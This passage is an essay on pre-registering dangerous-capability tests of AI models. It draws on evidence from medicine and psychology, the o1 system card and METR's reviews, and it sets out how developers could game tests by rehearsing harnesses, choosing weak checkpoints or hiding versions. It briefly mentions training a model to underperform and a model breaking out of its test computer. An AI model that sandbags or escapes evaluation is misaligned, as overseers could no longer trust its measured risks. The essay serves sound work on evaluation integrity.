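All of this assumes that the analyst writes the plan before seeing the data. A drug company cannot know how patients will respond before it treats them, but Heron's developer owns the model and can test it at any time. It could try ten harnesses, find one that scores 57%, register that one, and run it again for the record. The registration would then be worthless, even though the developer had followed its plan exactly. For a related reason, Olken sets aside studies of existing datasets, where no obvious date separates the writing of the plan from the arrival of the data.

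Vaccaro acknowledges the problem, and the template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the plan. They must also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

Other protocols require the plan earlier. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, requires assessors to file it in a time-stamped repository before running even a pilot test, and to document any later changes. The International Network recommends that assessors get the experiments and a draft report approved before they start setting up the model. This deadline matters for an outside assessor, who receives the model on a known day, but means little for a developer that has had the model all along.

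The dates in Heron's plan partly solve this. On 1 February the company commits to testing a checkpoint that will not exist until March, so it cannot have tested that checkpoint already. But it can still rehearse on the January checkpoints, which may well fail most of the same tasks.

Unseen tasks remove more of the advantage. An AI assessor could write new hacking tasks and keep them from the developer until the test. Economists have suggested a similar approach, according to a World Bank blog post on split samples, in which researchers explore one part of a dataset and confirm their findings on the rest.

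Testing on new tasks corrects for a harness that scored low in rehearsal by luck, but not for one that is actually weak. If Heron's true solve rate on such tasks is 63.4% with each of ten harnesses and the company registers the one that scored lowest, testing on 200 new tasks brings the chance of wrongly clearing Heron back to 16%. If the company has found a harness so poor that Heron's true solve rate is only 55%, Heron will score below the threshold about nine times in ten, even on new tasks.

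Keeping the tasks secret is also hard. Once Heron attempts them on the developer's computers, the developer can record them, so the assessor may need new tasks for every assessment.

*Complete run logs* would expose the rehearsal. The International Network advises assessors to keep full records of every run, label each one as debugging, development or final testing, and note the settings they discarded. If every entry also contains a hash of the previous one, nobody can delete an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. But the log won't show a run that nobody entered. Heron's test is only 1,000 attempts, which a company serving millions of users could easily hide among its ordinary computing. The log's main value is that, to hide a run, someone would have to sign a false statement that the log was complete. In Kasy and Spiess's terms, the company would have to lie, not just withhold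 results.

The strongest of the three replies is for the assessor to run the test, using its own harness and tasks the company hasn't seen. The company can rehearse as much as it wants, but what it learns is of little use because it no longer chooses the settings. It could still hand over a weaker model or train Heron to do badly on this kind of task.

The assessor would now have the discretion, and it may also prefer an uneventful result if it relies on the developer for fees or access. It should therefore register its own plan, which would be more credible than a plan from the developer because the assessor does not yet have the model.

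### What a rigid plan loses

Economists who have used these plans complain most about the effort. Olken imagines a paper with ten follow-up analyses, each with a positive, negative or zero result that determines the next question. Planning for every path would mean writing out 3¹⁰, or 59,049, analyses in advance, nearly all of them pointless. Researchers also learn from surprises, but a strict reader would discount any analysis they had not planned.

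A plan can't anticipate every event. Olken describes a study of scholarships in Kenya in which lightning struck a school, some villagers connected the strike with the charity running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers had a good reason to leave those schools out of some analyses, but they could hardly have written a rule for this in advance.

A plan can specify in advance how to respond to likely contingencies. Vaccaro's template, for instance, allows a researcher to register that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Heron's developer could commit to two more weeks of elicitation if the model still refuses more than a few tasks.

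The economists' complaint also applies less to a threshold test than to most research. Olken thinks that plans work best for simple studies with one clear outcome, like Heron's test. *In Praise of Moderation*, a later paper on plans in economics, recommends short plans in most cases but makes an exception where someone involved in the study has a vested interest, as an AI developer does when testing its own product. Its writers included editors of several leading economics journals, according to the World Bank's *Pre-analysis plans and Registered Reports*.

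*Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* (Coffman and Niederle, 2015) argues that such plans add less when a study can be repeated. The objection seems especially relevant to AI, because an automated test is much easier to repeat than a field experiment. But outsiders can repeat Heron's test only if the company gives them the model, and they would need to repeat it before release. Vaccaro also notes that rerunning a published experiment reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish. An assessor would learn more by trying a different harness.

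Unplanned findings remain a difficulty. If Heron breaks out of the test computer during an attempt, any sensible regulator would take that into account, even if the plan mentioned only passwords. One could let unplanned findings count against a model but never in its favour. But Kasy and Spiess show that a rule works only if reporting more never leaves the analyst worse off, because otherwise the analyst will withhold findings. A developer would have a reason not to look for findings that could only hurt it, so someone else would have to read the logs.

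## Has registering plans changed what gets reported?

Medicine has the longest experience of compulsory registration, and psychologists have checked closely whether researchers follow the plans they file. Researchers in both fields usually hope for a positive result, such as evidence that a drug works. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities hope to find none, so if registration also made hoped-for results less common in AI tests, developers should find dangerous capabilities more often.

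### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%).

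Before publication, the later investigators had all registered their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires them to declare their primary and secondary outcomes. None of the earlier investigators had done so, and seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials, or 48% to 56%, which is almost the same rate as before 2000.

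Kaplan and Irvin also checked several rival explanations. A new drug is less likely to show a benefit over an effective treatment than over a placebo, but about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%). Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Many of the early trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. But the paper's tables show that among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, about half found a benefit before 2000 and about one in 20 did afterwards.

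This does not prove that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Treatments also often appear less effective in larger trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials and found that they tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials before them. Only 33 of the 120 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

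Kaplan and Irvin therefore describe an association without claiming causation. However, in the 12 trials that found a benefit on an outcome other than the primary one, the investigators had an incentive to switch outcomes but did not.

### Plans that journals accept before the results exist

Psychology has a stricter form of registration, the Registered Report. Before anyone knows the results, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, so the researchers don't need to make the results look better to get published.

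Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

This gap is even larger than the one in heart trials, and a general change over time cannot explain it because both groups of papers came from the same period. But researchers chose which format to use, and those with a doubtful hypothesis may have preferred a journal that would publish them whatever the result. Also, 41 of the 71 Registered Reports were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original finding. Replications explain only a little of the gap, since the other 30 reports had a success rate of 50%. The new hypotheses in Registered Reports may also have been riskier, which is harder to rule out. Still, a 96% success rate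 is hard to believe for any field that tests uncertain ideas, so selective reporting probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

### Researchers who register and then deviate

In ordinary registration, no journal commits to the plan, and researchers often depart from it. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, examined 27 studies published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none.

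Medical trials have the same problem. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) monitored five leading medical journals that had endorsed a common standard for reporting trials, and compared the outcomes reported for each new trial with those in its registry entry or protocol. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a later paper that summarises the project, says the reports of 67 trials left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change, an average of more than five of each per trial.

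Goldacre and colleagues judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

Neither project can show whether registration reduces switching, because neither included comparable studies without a plan. They also did not establish why investigators dropped outcomes, which might be to hide a bad result or because the journal wanted a shorter paper. Both projects show that filing a plan does not by itself make researchers follow it, even when the registry is public and the journal is prestigious. The registries were still useful, because nobody could have counted the 354 missing outcomes without the original plans.

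The switching in COMPare seems to conflict with the restraint in the heart trials. One likely reason is that the NHLBI was closely involved in most of its later trials and could notice if investigators changed the main outcome, whereas the journals in COMPare had endorsed the right standard but apparently did not check papers against it.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

Registration remains rare in AI safety research. One exception, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a harness. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. They did not cover dangerous capabilities, but dangerous capability tests involve many of the same choices about harnesses, scoring and exclusions.

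Gringras registered a plan for five models and 52,340 evaluations, with hypotheses, scoring rules and a margin for deciding that a harness made no practical difference. Gringras then added a sixth model before unblinding. The final dataset had 62,808 responses, of which Gringras excluded 2,696 (for example, because they were empty or came from the wrong model) and analysed 60,112.

That margin was two percentage points either way, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model. A harness counted as equivalent to using the model directly if its 90% confidence interval fell entirely inside the margin. Two of the three harnesses passed. One let the model work in steps with simple tools, and the other added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, with intervals reaching down to −1.2 and −1.4.

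Both harnesses would have failed with a margin of one point. Someone who saw the intervals first could therefore have picked a margin to get either answer, and registering the margin beforehand removed that option. An AI developer that wants to claim a new version is no more dangerous than the last one would likewise need to register a margin. Otherwise it could run a small, noisy test, find no significant difference, and present that result as evidence that the two versions are equally safe.

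The third harness split each question into parts, had the model answer the parts separately, and combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

A registered average can still mislead by hiding opposite effects on different tests or models. The critic harness lowered scores on the bias test by 7.5 points and raised them on the truthfulness test by 4.1, so the effects partly cancelled out. The question-splitting harness barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras reported these differences and argues against using a single combined score to decide whether to release a model. A company could instead have registered the average and accurately reported only that.

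### Twenty-nine choices, three of them varied

Gringras's plan also listed 29 choices that an analyst could make in different ways, such as which AI model judges the answers and how to treat answers that the software cannot read. It called for repeating the analysis under roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of these choices to see whether the conclusion held.

The main analysis varied only three choices: which tests to include, which models to include, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe. The harm from splitting questions was statistically significant in all 18 resulting combinations, while the small effect of the step-by-step harness was significant in 12. A broader exploratory analysis varied nine choices in 384 combinations. Most of the 29 choices therefore remained untested, but readers can see this because the plan listed them and Gringras disclosed the reduction.

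The method for recognising a refusal mattered a great deal. The plan specified an AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used software that searched for keywords, and Gringras acknowledges that this departed from the registration. The keyword method can mistake long-winded reasoning for partial compliance. Its verdicts agreed only modestly with the judge's, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

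The current version compares the keyword method with the judge on five exploratory findings. Only one, a fall in unnecessary refusals, was much the same under both (15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge). The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. For example, intermediate steps in a harness appeared to leak information 39.3% of the time with keywords, compared with 4.4% with the judge. One measure of how DeepSeek's model handled borderline requests fell 14.2 points with keywords but rose 3.6 points with the judge.

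Here registration changed what a paper reported, because the final version returned to the scoring method in the plan. But registration did not prevent the departure from the plan, and an earlier version had already included the unstable results. Registration also could not show which method was right. The main evidence for the judge is that a second AI judge gave the same verdict about 95% of the time.

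Registration does not prevent programming errors either. In a side experiment, a script meant to extract one-letter answers extracted the pronoun "I" instead, which inflated the gap between two harnesses to 48 points. Fixing the error cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the models' answers, after the repeated analyses had failed to reveal it.

### The best-known result was exploratory

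Gringras found that a question's format can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Five models answered the same 220 questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of unbiased answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, and the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

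This experiment was not in the registered plan. Gringras thought of it after the question-splitting harness did badly, partly because that harness usually dropped the answer options. The design was frozen before data collection began, but the paper labels the experiment exploratory. Software scored the multiple-choice answers against a key, while an AI judge scored the open ones, so the 5 to 20 points are the combined effect of changing the format and the scoring.

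That makes the finding about models less certain, but a developer that could choose both the format and the scoring would still have more influence over the result than the ±2-point margin suggests. A plan for a dangerous capability test should therefore fix both.

### When the registered test measures the wrong thing

Gringras's original plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular design feature, and did not test whether a model flatters users. Gringras realised this after early data collection had begun and filed an addendum with 500 new questions in which a user expresses a strong opinion. Gringras kept the original questions in the paper as a control, to show whether harnesses also disrupt simple recall.

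A rigid rule against changes would have produced a worse study. No harness significantly reduced any model's score on the factual questions, so if these had kept their original label as a sycophancy test, the results would have suggested that harnesses never make sycophancy worse. The new questions revealed Opus's 16.8-point drop.

But a developer could abuse the same freedom by claiming to find a flaw in any test that its model did badly on. The addendum guards against this because it is in the public record and Gringras reported the results of the questions it replaced. Outside readers can therefore compare the two sets of questions and judge whether the reason for the change was genuine. For dangerous capability tests, a regulator could require both safeguards, and also require someone other than the developer to approve the replacement.

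The paper is also open about other departures from the plan. It lists nine, four of which Gringras later corrected. The remaining five include a different statistical model and a limit on answer length that a configuration error had set too low. Gringras also registered a separate plan to use new questions in a follow-up experiment, but reused 600 from the main study and did not run the registered tests. The paper discloses these changes and treats the follow-up as purely descriptive. Claesen and colleagues found that such openness is far from the norm in psychology, and here it depended on the author's choice to provide it.

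### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant registered study for dangerous capabilities. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

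Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before the people analysing the data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers from a public service run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance the times at which it would take the numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody kept redrawing the groups to get an assignment they preferred.

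The team then made several changes and disclosed them. It replaced the main statistical test because too few participants had succeeded for the original one to be reliable. After the laboratory work had ended, it also cut the amount of virus required for success in one task to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach that target. The task counted towards the primary outcome, but the researchers made the change without knowing which group it would benefit.

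AI developers know which model they are testing, but they can still get some of this protection by hiding the model's identity from the people or programs that score the answers. Gringras removed traces of the model and harness from answers before giving them to the AI judge.

The results look quite different depending on the starting point. In the table, P is the probability that AI users would do at least this much better by chance if AI made no difference.

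| Outcome | Status | AI and internet | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | Registered primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | Secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 90% of sessions | Planned supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Success on a "typical" task, estimated from all five | Devised afterwards | – | – | 1.4 times as likely with AI (range 0.7 to 2.6) |

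The primary result suggests that AI did not help. Someone who began with the third row could report that AI significantly improved a basic laboratory skill. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which would sound even more alarming. Readers can use the registration to see which of these outcomes the researchers committed to before they could know the results.

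It also helps in judging the cell culture result. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary tasks, arguing that each measured a separate skill. The usual correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%, and neither P = 0.059 nor P = 0.025 would meet it.

### A null result that says little

Reading the primary outcome strictly protects patients from useless treatments in a drug trial, but in a trial of dangerous capabilities it can make a model look safer than the evidence justifies. In one such trial, only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

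Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues state this limitation prominently and conclude that AI offered a modest benefit.

A developer could deliberately exploit the same weakness. If it registered a primary outcome that almost nobody can achieve, with or without AI, it could follow its plan exactly and would very probably find no significant difference. In medicine, registration mainly guards against false claims of success. For AI, a regulator would also have to check before the test that the outcome is achievable and the sample is large enough to detect a worrying effect.

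The kind of task matters at least as much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot can help more with answering biology questions than with growing cells. But a company that could choose between these outcomes after seeing both results could present either conclusion, and one that had to choose beforehand could still make a good guess about which would be more reassuring.

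### Compulsion and comparison

Registering medical trials became hard to avoid because institutions that researchers depend on started requiring it. A 1997 US law led to the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov, and a few years later major journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance.

An AI company has no such dependence, because it can publish its test results on its own website or release a model without publishing them. Gringras and Hong's team both registered their plans voluntarily, and neither was testing a model of their own. Hong's trial received some industry funding from the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. These studies show that registration is practical for AI research, but they offer little evidence about what a developer would do when testing its own model close to a launch date,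 particularly if it could run the test privately first.

Public plans also let anyone check the results against them. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials with their registry entries without needing permission from the investigators or the journals. If a plan is sealed, only the regulator can make that comparison. It would have to do so every time, because COMPare suggests that endorsing a standard achieves little unless someone checks papers against it.

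Registered Reports are the hardest approach to copy. A regulator could approve a developer's plan before the test, much as a journal does with a study. But the journal also agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, which removes the researchers' reason to prefer one result. A developer would still have a reason to prefer a result below the threshold, because crossing it means paying for safeguards.

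## Who should choose which version of the model is tested?

A developer can follow its registered plan exactly and still get a reassuring score by testing a weak version of its model. It usually has dozens of versions to choose from, and there are legitimate reasons to test several of them.

### Why one model has many versions

A company saves intermediate checkpoints throughout training. The near-final ones differ from the released version only in their last rounds of fine-tuning. The released version can change too. For example, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024 and launched an improved o1 twelve days later.

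A company may have an unreleased version of a model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This version is often the better one to test, because refusals can hide what a model knows. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, reported that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. On the questions they did answer, both beat the unreleased model that SecureBio was assessing.

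A company can also train a version specifically for a dangerous task, to see how capable an attacker could make the model. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risks by not testing such versions. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so.

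The version that should be tested depends on the danger. For misuse by customers, it is the released model, preferably with its refusals removed, since a determined attacker may get around them. For an accident inside the company, it is the most capable model that staff are running, which the company may never release. For theft, every checkpoint on the company's servers matters, because a thief could take any of them.

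### Testing the released model or leaving a margin

A company can test the exact model it will release. The result then needs no adjustment, but the company has to finish training, wait for the assessment, and retest if it changes the model. Or it can test an earlier checkpoint and require a score far enough below the threshold to allow for later improvement.

Suppose Heron's developer tests a checkpoint in March and plans to release the model in May. The developer's previous models gained at most eight percentage points on this test over the same stage of training, and chance could shift the score by seven points. The threshold is 60%, so the March checkpoint must score below 60 − 8 − 7 = 45%. If it scores 57%, the developer has to test the finished model or add the safeguards.

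Leaving a margin suits slow tests, such as trials with human participants, and models that are far below the threshold. It is less useful for a model that is already close, because the model cannot pass with any practical margin. Past gains are also a poor guide if the developer has changed how it trains its models. A developer could also adjust the size of the margin to suit itself, so the assessment plan should state it.

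Either strategy is defensible, much more so than testing an earlier checkpoint and applying the result to the released model with no margin, which is roughly what OpenAI did with o1.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing o1

In its system card for o1, the document describing the model's tests, OpenAI (2024) reported testing two versions with the same base model. It tested the version released on 5 December for harmful content, but it used a near-final checkpoint for the tests behind o1's risk ratings, including those on hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements, such as following instructions and formats better, and concluded that the earlier results still applied.

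The hacking results give a reason to doubt that conclusion. OpenAI gave the near-final checkpoint 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions. The checkpoint solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at university level and 13% at professional level. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and then improved o1's instruction following before releasing it. The released model may therefore have been better at hacking than the published scores suggested, but the card doesn't report a rerun of the tests on that model.

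The rating was probably right. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview as low risk for cybersecurity, so o1 would have had to do better than o1-preview to reach the next level. There is also no sign that OpenAI wanted a low score, which made its new product look worse than the old one, so haste is a more likely explanation.

OpenAI added its account of the two versions on 19 December, two weeks after the release. By then, people had noticed that o1 seemed to have got worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon told them that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint and that the released model was better. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected that safety testing a weaker model defeats the purpose of testing before release. He also had to guess which version each test had used. He guessed that the harmful content tests used an old checkpoint and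 that METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had tested the final model. According to the updated card, the harmful content tests used the final model and METR tested an earlier checkpoint.

Even the updated card is inconsistent. In its note, OpenAI says outside experts did all their testing on the near-final checkpoint, but elsewhere in the card it says they used various versions between October and early December.

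OpenAI handled the smaller o3-mini better. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, only the outside experts' work and two persuasion tests involving people used a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests ran on the launched version. This division is sensible because a company can rerun an automated test overnight but can't quickly repeat weeks of human work.

### Five ways to choose

With o1, the developer *chose which version to test*. This is quick, and nobody knows the models better. But the developer also has the most to gain from a low score, and outsiders must rely on it to explain what it did.

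A regulator could instead *fix the version by rule*. Heron's plan does this by specifying the last checkpoint saved before noon on 1 March. This leaves nothing to negotiate, and anyone with the company's records can check whether the company complied. However, a developer that knows the date can schedule its training around it, for example by postponing the most useful stage until 2 March. A rule that requires testing the released model is harder to evade, though it leaves out models that only staff use.

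Under another arrangement, the *assessor picks from a complete list* of saved versions, with notes on how the developer trained each one, how it scored on short tests and who has been using it. The assessor can then look for the version the developer would least want tested. The main difficulty is making sure the list is complete.

The assessor could also draw versions at random from that list. The developer can't predict the draw, so it can't prepare for it, and nobody can accuse the assessor of favouritism. The random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls, like the public service that Hong's team used to assign its novices to groups.

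Finally, the assessor could make an *unannounced request* for the most capable model in use that day, to be handed over within 24 hours. The developer would have little time to prepare a weaker substitute. These requests have to be frequent if models are used only briefly. If staff used an unusually capable model for only 30 days, four requests a year, each on a random day, would have about a 29% chance of catching it, and twelve would have about a 64% chance. The developer could still hand over its second-best model, so the assessor would need to check the model it received against records of what staff were using.

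### Drawing from 40 checkpoints

Suppose Heron's log lists 40 checkpoints, of which four are unusually good at hacking, and the assessor can afford to test five. The chance that a random draw misses all four is

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

so the assessor finds at least one about 43% of the time. The table compares this with some other ways of choosing, and with two ways of tampering with the list.

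| How the assessor chooses | Chance of testing at least one of the four |
|---|---|
| One at random | 10% |
| Five at random | 43% |
| Seventeen at random | 90% |
| Five at random, but the developer left two of the four off the list | 25% |
| Five at random, but the developer added 40 weak checkpoints to the list | 23% |
| Five at random from a shortlist of ten that includes all four | 98% |
| Three from that shortlist and two from the rest of the log | 87% |

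Drawing checkpoints at random is a poor way to find something rare, but it works better as a check against widespread misbehaviour. If a developer mislabelled half its checkpoints, for example, five random draws would almost certainly include a mislabelled one.

Knowing which checkpoints are likely to be capable helps the assessor far more than testing extra ones at random. The assessor might build the shortlist in the table by ranking the checkpoints on a short programming test. Even if only two of the four capable checkpoints made the shortlist, testing five of its ten entries at random would still find at least one of them 78% of the time.

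But the assessor would be relying on the developer's notes. If the developer had understated the scores of those four checkpoints so that none made the shortlist, an assessor who tested only shortlisted versions would miss them all. Spending two of the five tests on random draws from the 37 checkpoints not on the shortlist would give a 21% chance of finding at least one. When the notes are accurate, this precaution lowers the chance of success from 98% to 87%, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

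If the developer leaves all four checkpoints off the list, the assessor cannot pick any of them, whatever selection method it uses. The developer could also pad the list, which is harder to detect because every entry is genuine. A regulator therefore has to define which checkpoints belong on the list. It could require one for every fixed amount of computing used in training, plus any version that someone at the company used for anything except continuing the training.

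An assessor can check a company's list of models for omissions. Training software commonly numbers checkpoints by how far training has progressed, so a missing number stands out. The company's computing bills should roughly match the training runs it declares, and its usage records should not include a model that isn't on the list. These checks would probably expose a large hidden training run. A short round of fine-tuning could easily go undetected because it uses so little computing, yet it might be enough to make a model much better at hacking.

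Testing several versions also makes it more likely that one will score high by luck and cause a false alarm, so the assessor should retest the top scorer on new tasks. If the company never released or used that checkpoint, a confirmed high score is only indirect evidence about the company's product, though it shows what slightly different training could achieve.

A regulator should always require a test of the version that a company will release to the public. Having the assessor also pick versions from the full list is useful, and it becomes essential when the concern is a model that staff use internally.

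### METR's pilot with four companies

No assessor seems to have chosen from a complete list of models yet. The closest large-scale attempt is a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. It covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its "most capable internal model(s)" at the time, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how staff used them.

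The developers applied this rule themselves. Its great advantage is that it covers models that a test at release would miss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public, at least for the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes. But somebody still has to decide which model is the most capable. One model may be best at programming and another at biology, and a company could honestly submit either.

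METR's executive summary does not describe any check on whether the companies had withheld anything. The information about internal AI use and pace of progress would have made a serious deception harder, because a company hiding a much stronger model would have had to misrepresent those too. But this information still gives less assurance than seeing every version the company has.

Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. A company that disliked METR's private findings could have done this without the public learning that it had taken part. Companies testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena have a similar option.

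METR writes that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships. However, the companies had no right to approve the joint report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

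That improvement did not extend to every assessment. In June 2026, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. But the choice of versions was better than with o1, because OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

### The August to October exercise

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October 2026. It also names Amazon, along with the pilot's four participants, as a past partner in its risk assessments, but doesn't specify the exercise. METR has not yet published a joint report like the pilot's, and the latest entries in its *Updates*, from October and November, mostly concern single companies. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether METR changed how it selected models.

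The terms of its work did change that autumn, at least at Anthropic, although it is unclear whether the reviews there were part of the exercise. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

Two weeks later METR published work based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In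 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The 15 July date suggests a way to limit a developer's choice. If an assessor picks a date that has already passed, the company can no longer change which models it had that day, although it can still fail to mention one. The drawback is that the review leaves out any later models. METR's review came out almost four months after the date it covered, and by then the company's newest models may have been considerably more capable.

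### Security, cost and delay

A developer might reasonably refuse to show an outsider dozens of unreleased models, because every organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

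The assessor doesn't need a copy of the model, however. OpenAI let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface, so the weights could stay on OpenAI's computers. Online access is riskier for a version without safeguards, because an attacker with a stolen key could ask it dangerous questions until someone noticed. An assessor could test such versions on the developer's premises, using accounts that expire when the test ends, and could also read the list of checkpoints there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and gave information about computing and training as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

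A stronger objection is that testing more checkpoints takes more compute and staff time. Heron's plan allows 1,000 attempts of up to 2 million tokens each, or up to 2 billion tokens per checkpoint. Testing five checkpoints would take up to 10 billion tokens, and testing all 40 up to 80 billion. If the assessor also spent six weeks on elicitation for each checkpoint, staff time would probably become the bigger problem.

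A quick screening test would reduce the amount of testing needed. The assessor could give each of the 40 checkpoints one attempt at 50 tasks, for a total of 2,000 attempts, and then run the full assessment only on the few that did best. A score on 50 tasks is far too imprecise to judge whether a model crosses a threshold, but it may be good enough for choosing a shortlist.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar system, in which worrying results from quick automated tests trigger more intensive ones. The institute warns that the quick tests have low accuracy and may miss a model's most advanced abilities. It also says it is unclear how well they predict the results of longer tests. A checkpoint that needs careful prompting to show its abilities might therefore never make the shortlist.

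Screening doesn't help in trials with human participants, because no company will repeat a laboratory trial like Hong's for five checkpoints. The assessor has to pick one version early and leave a margin for any capability gained in later training.

By the institute's figures, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and the most thorough kind can take several more. A company with a launch date will not want to wait until training ends to start testing.

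The institute suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model overtakes the previous best during training, or when the company adds new tools or fine-tunes it for a particular field. At release, the assessor would then mainly need to check what had changed since the last full test. OpenAI could have rerun the hacking challenges on the released version of o1, since software can score such tasks automatically. That would have answered the question about o1's improved instruction-following without repeating the outside experts' work.

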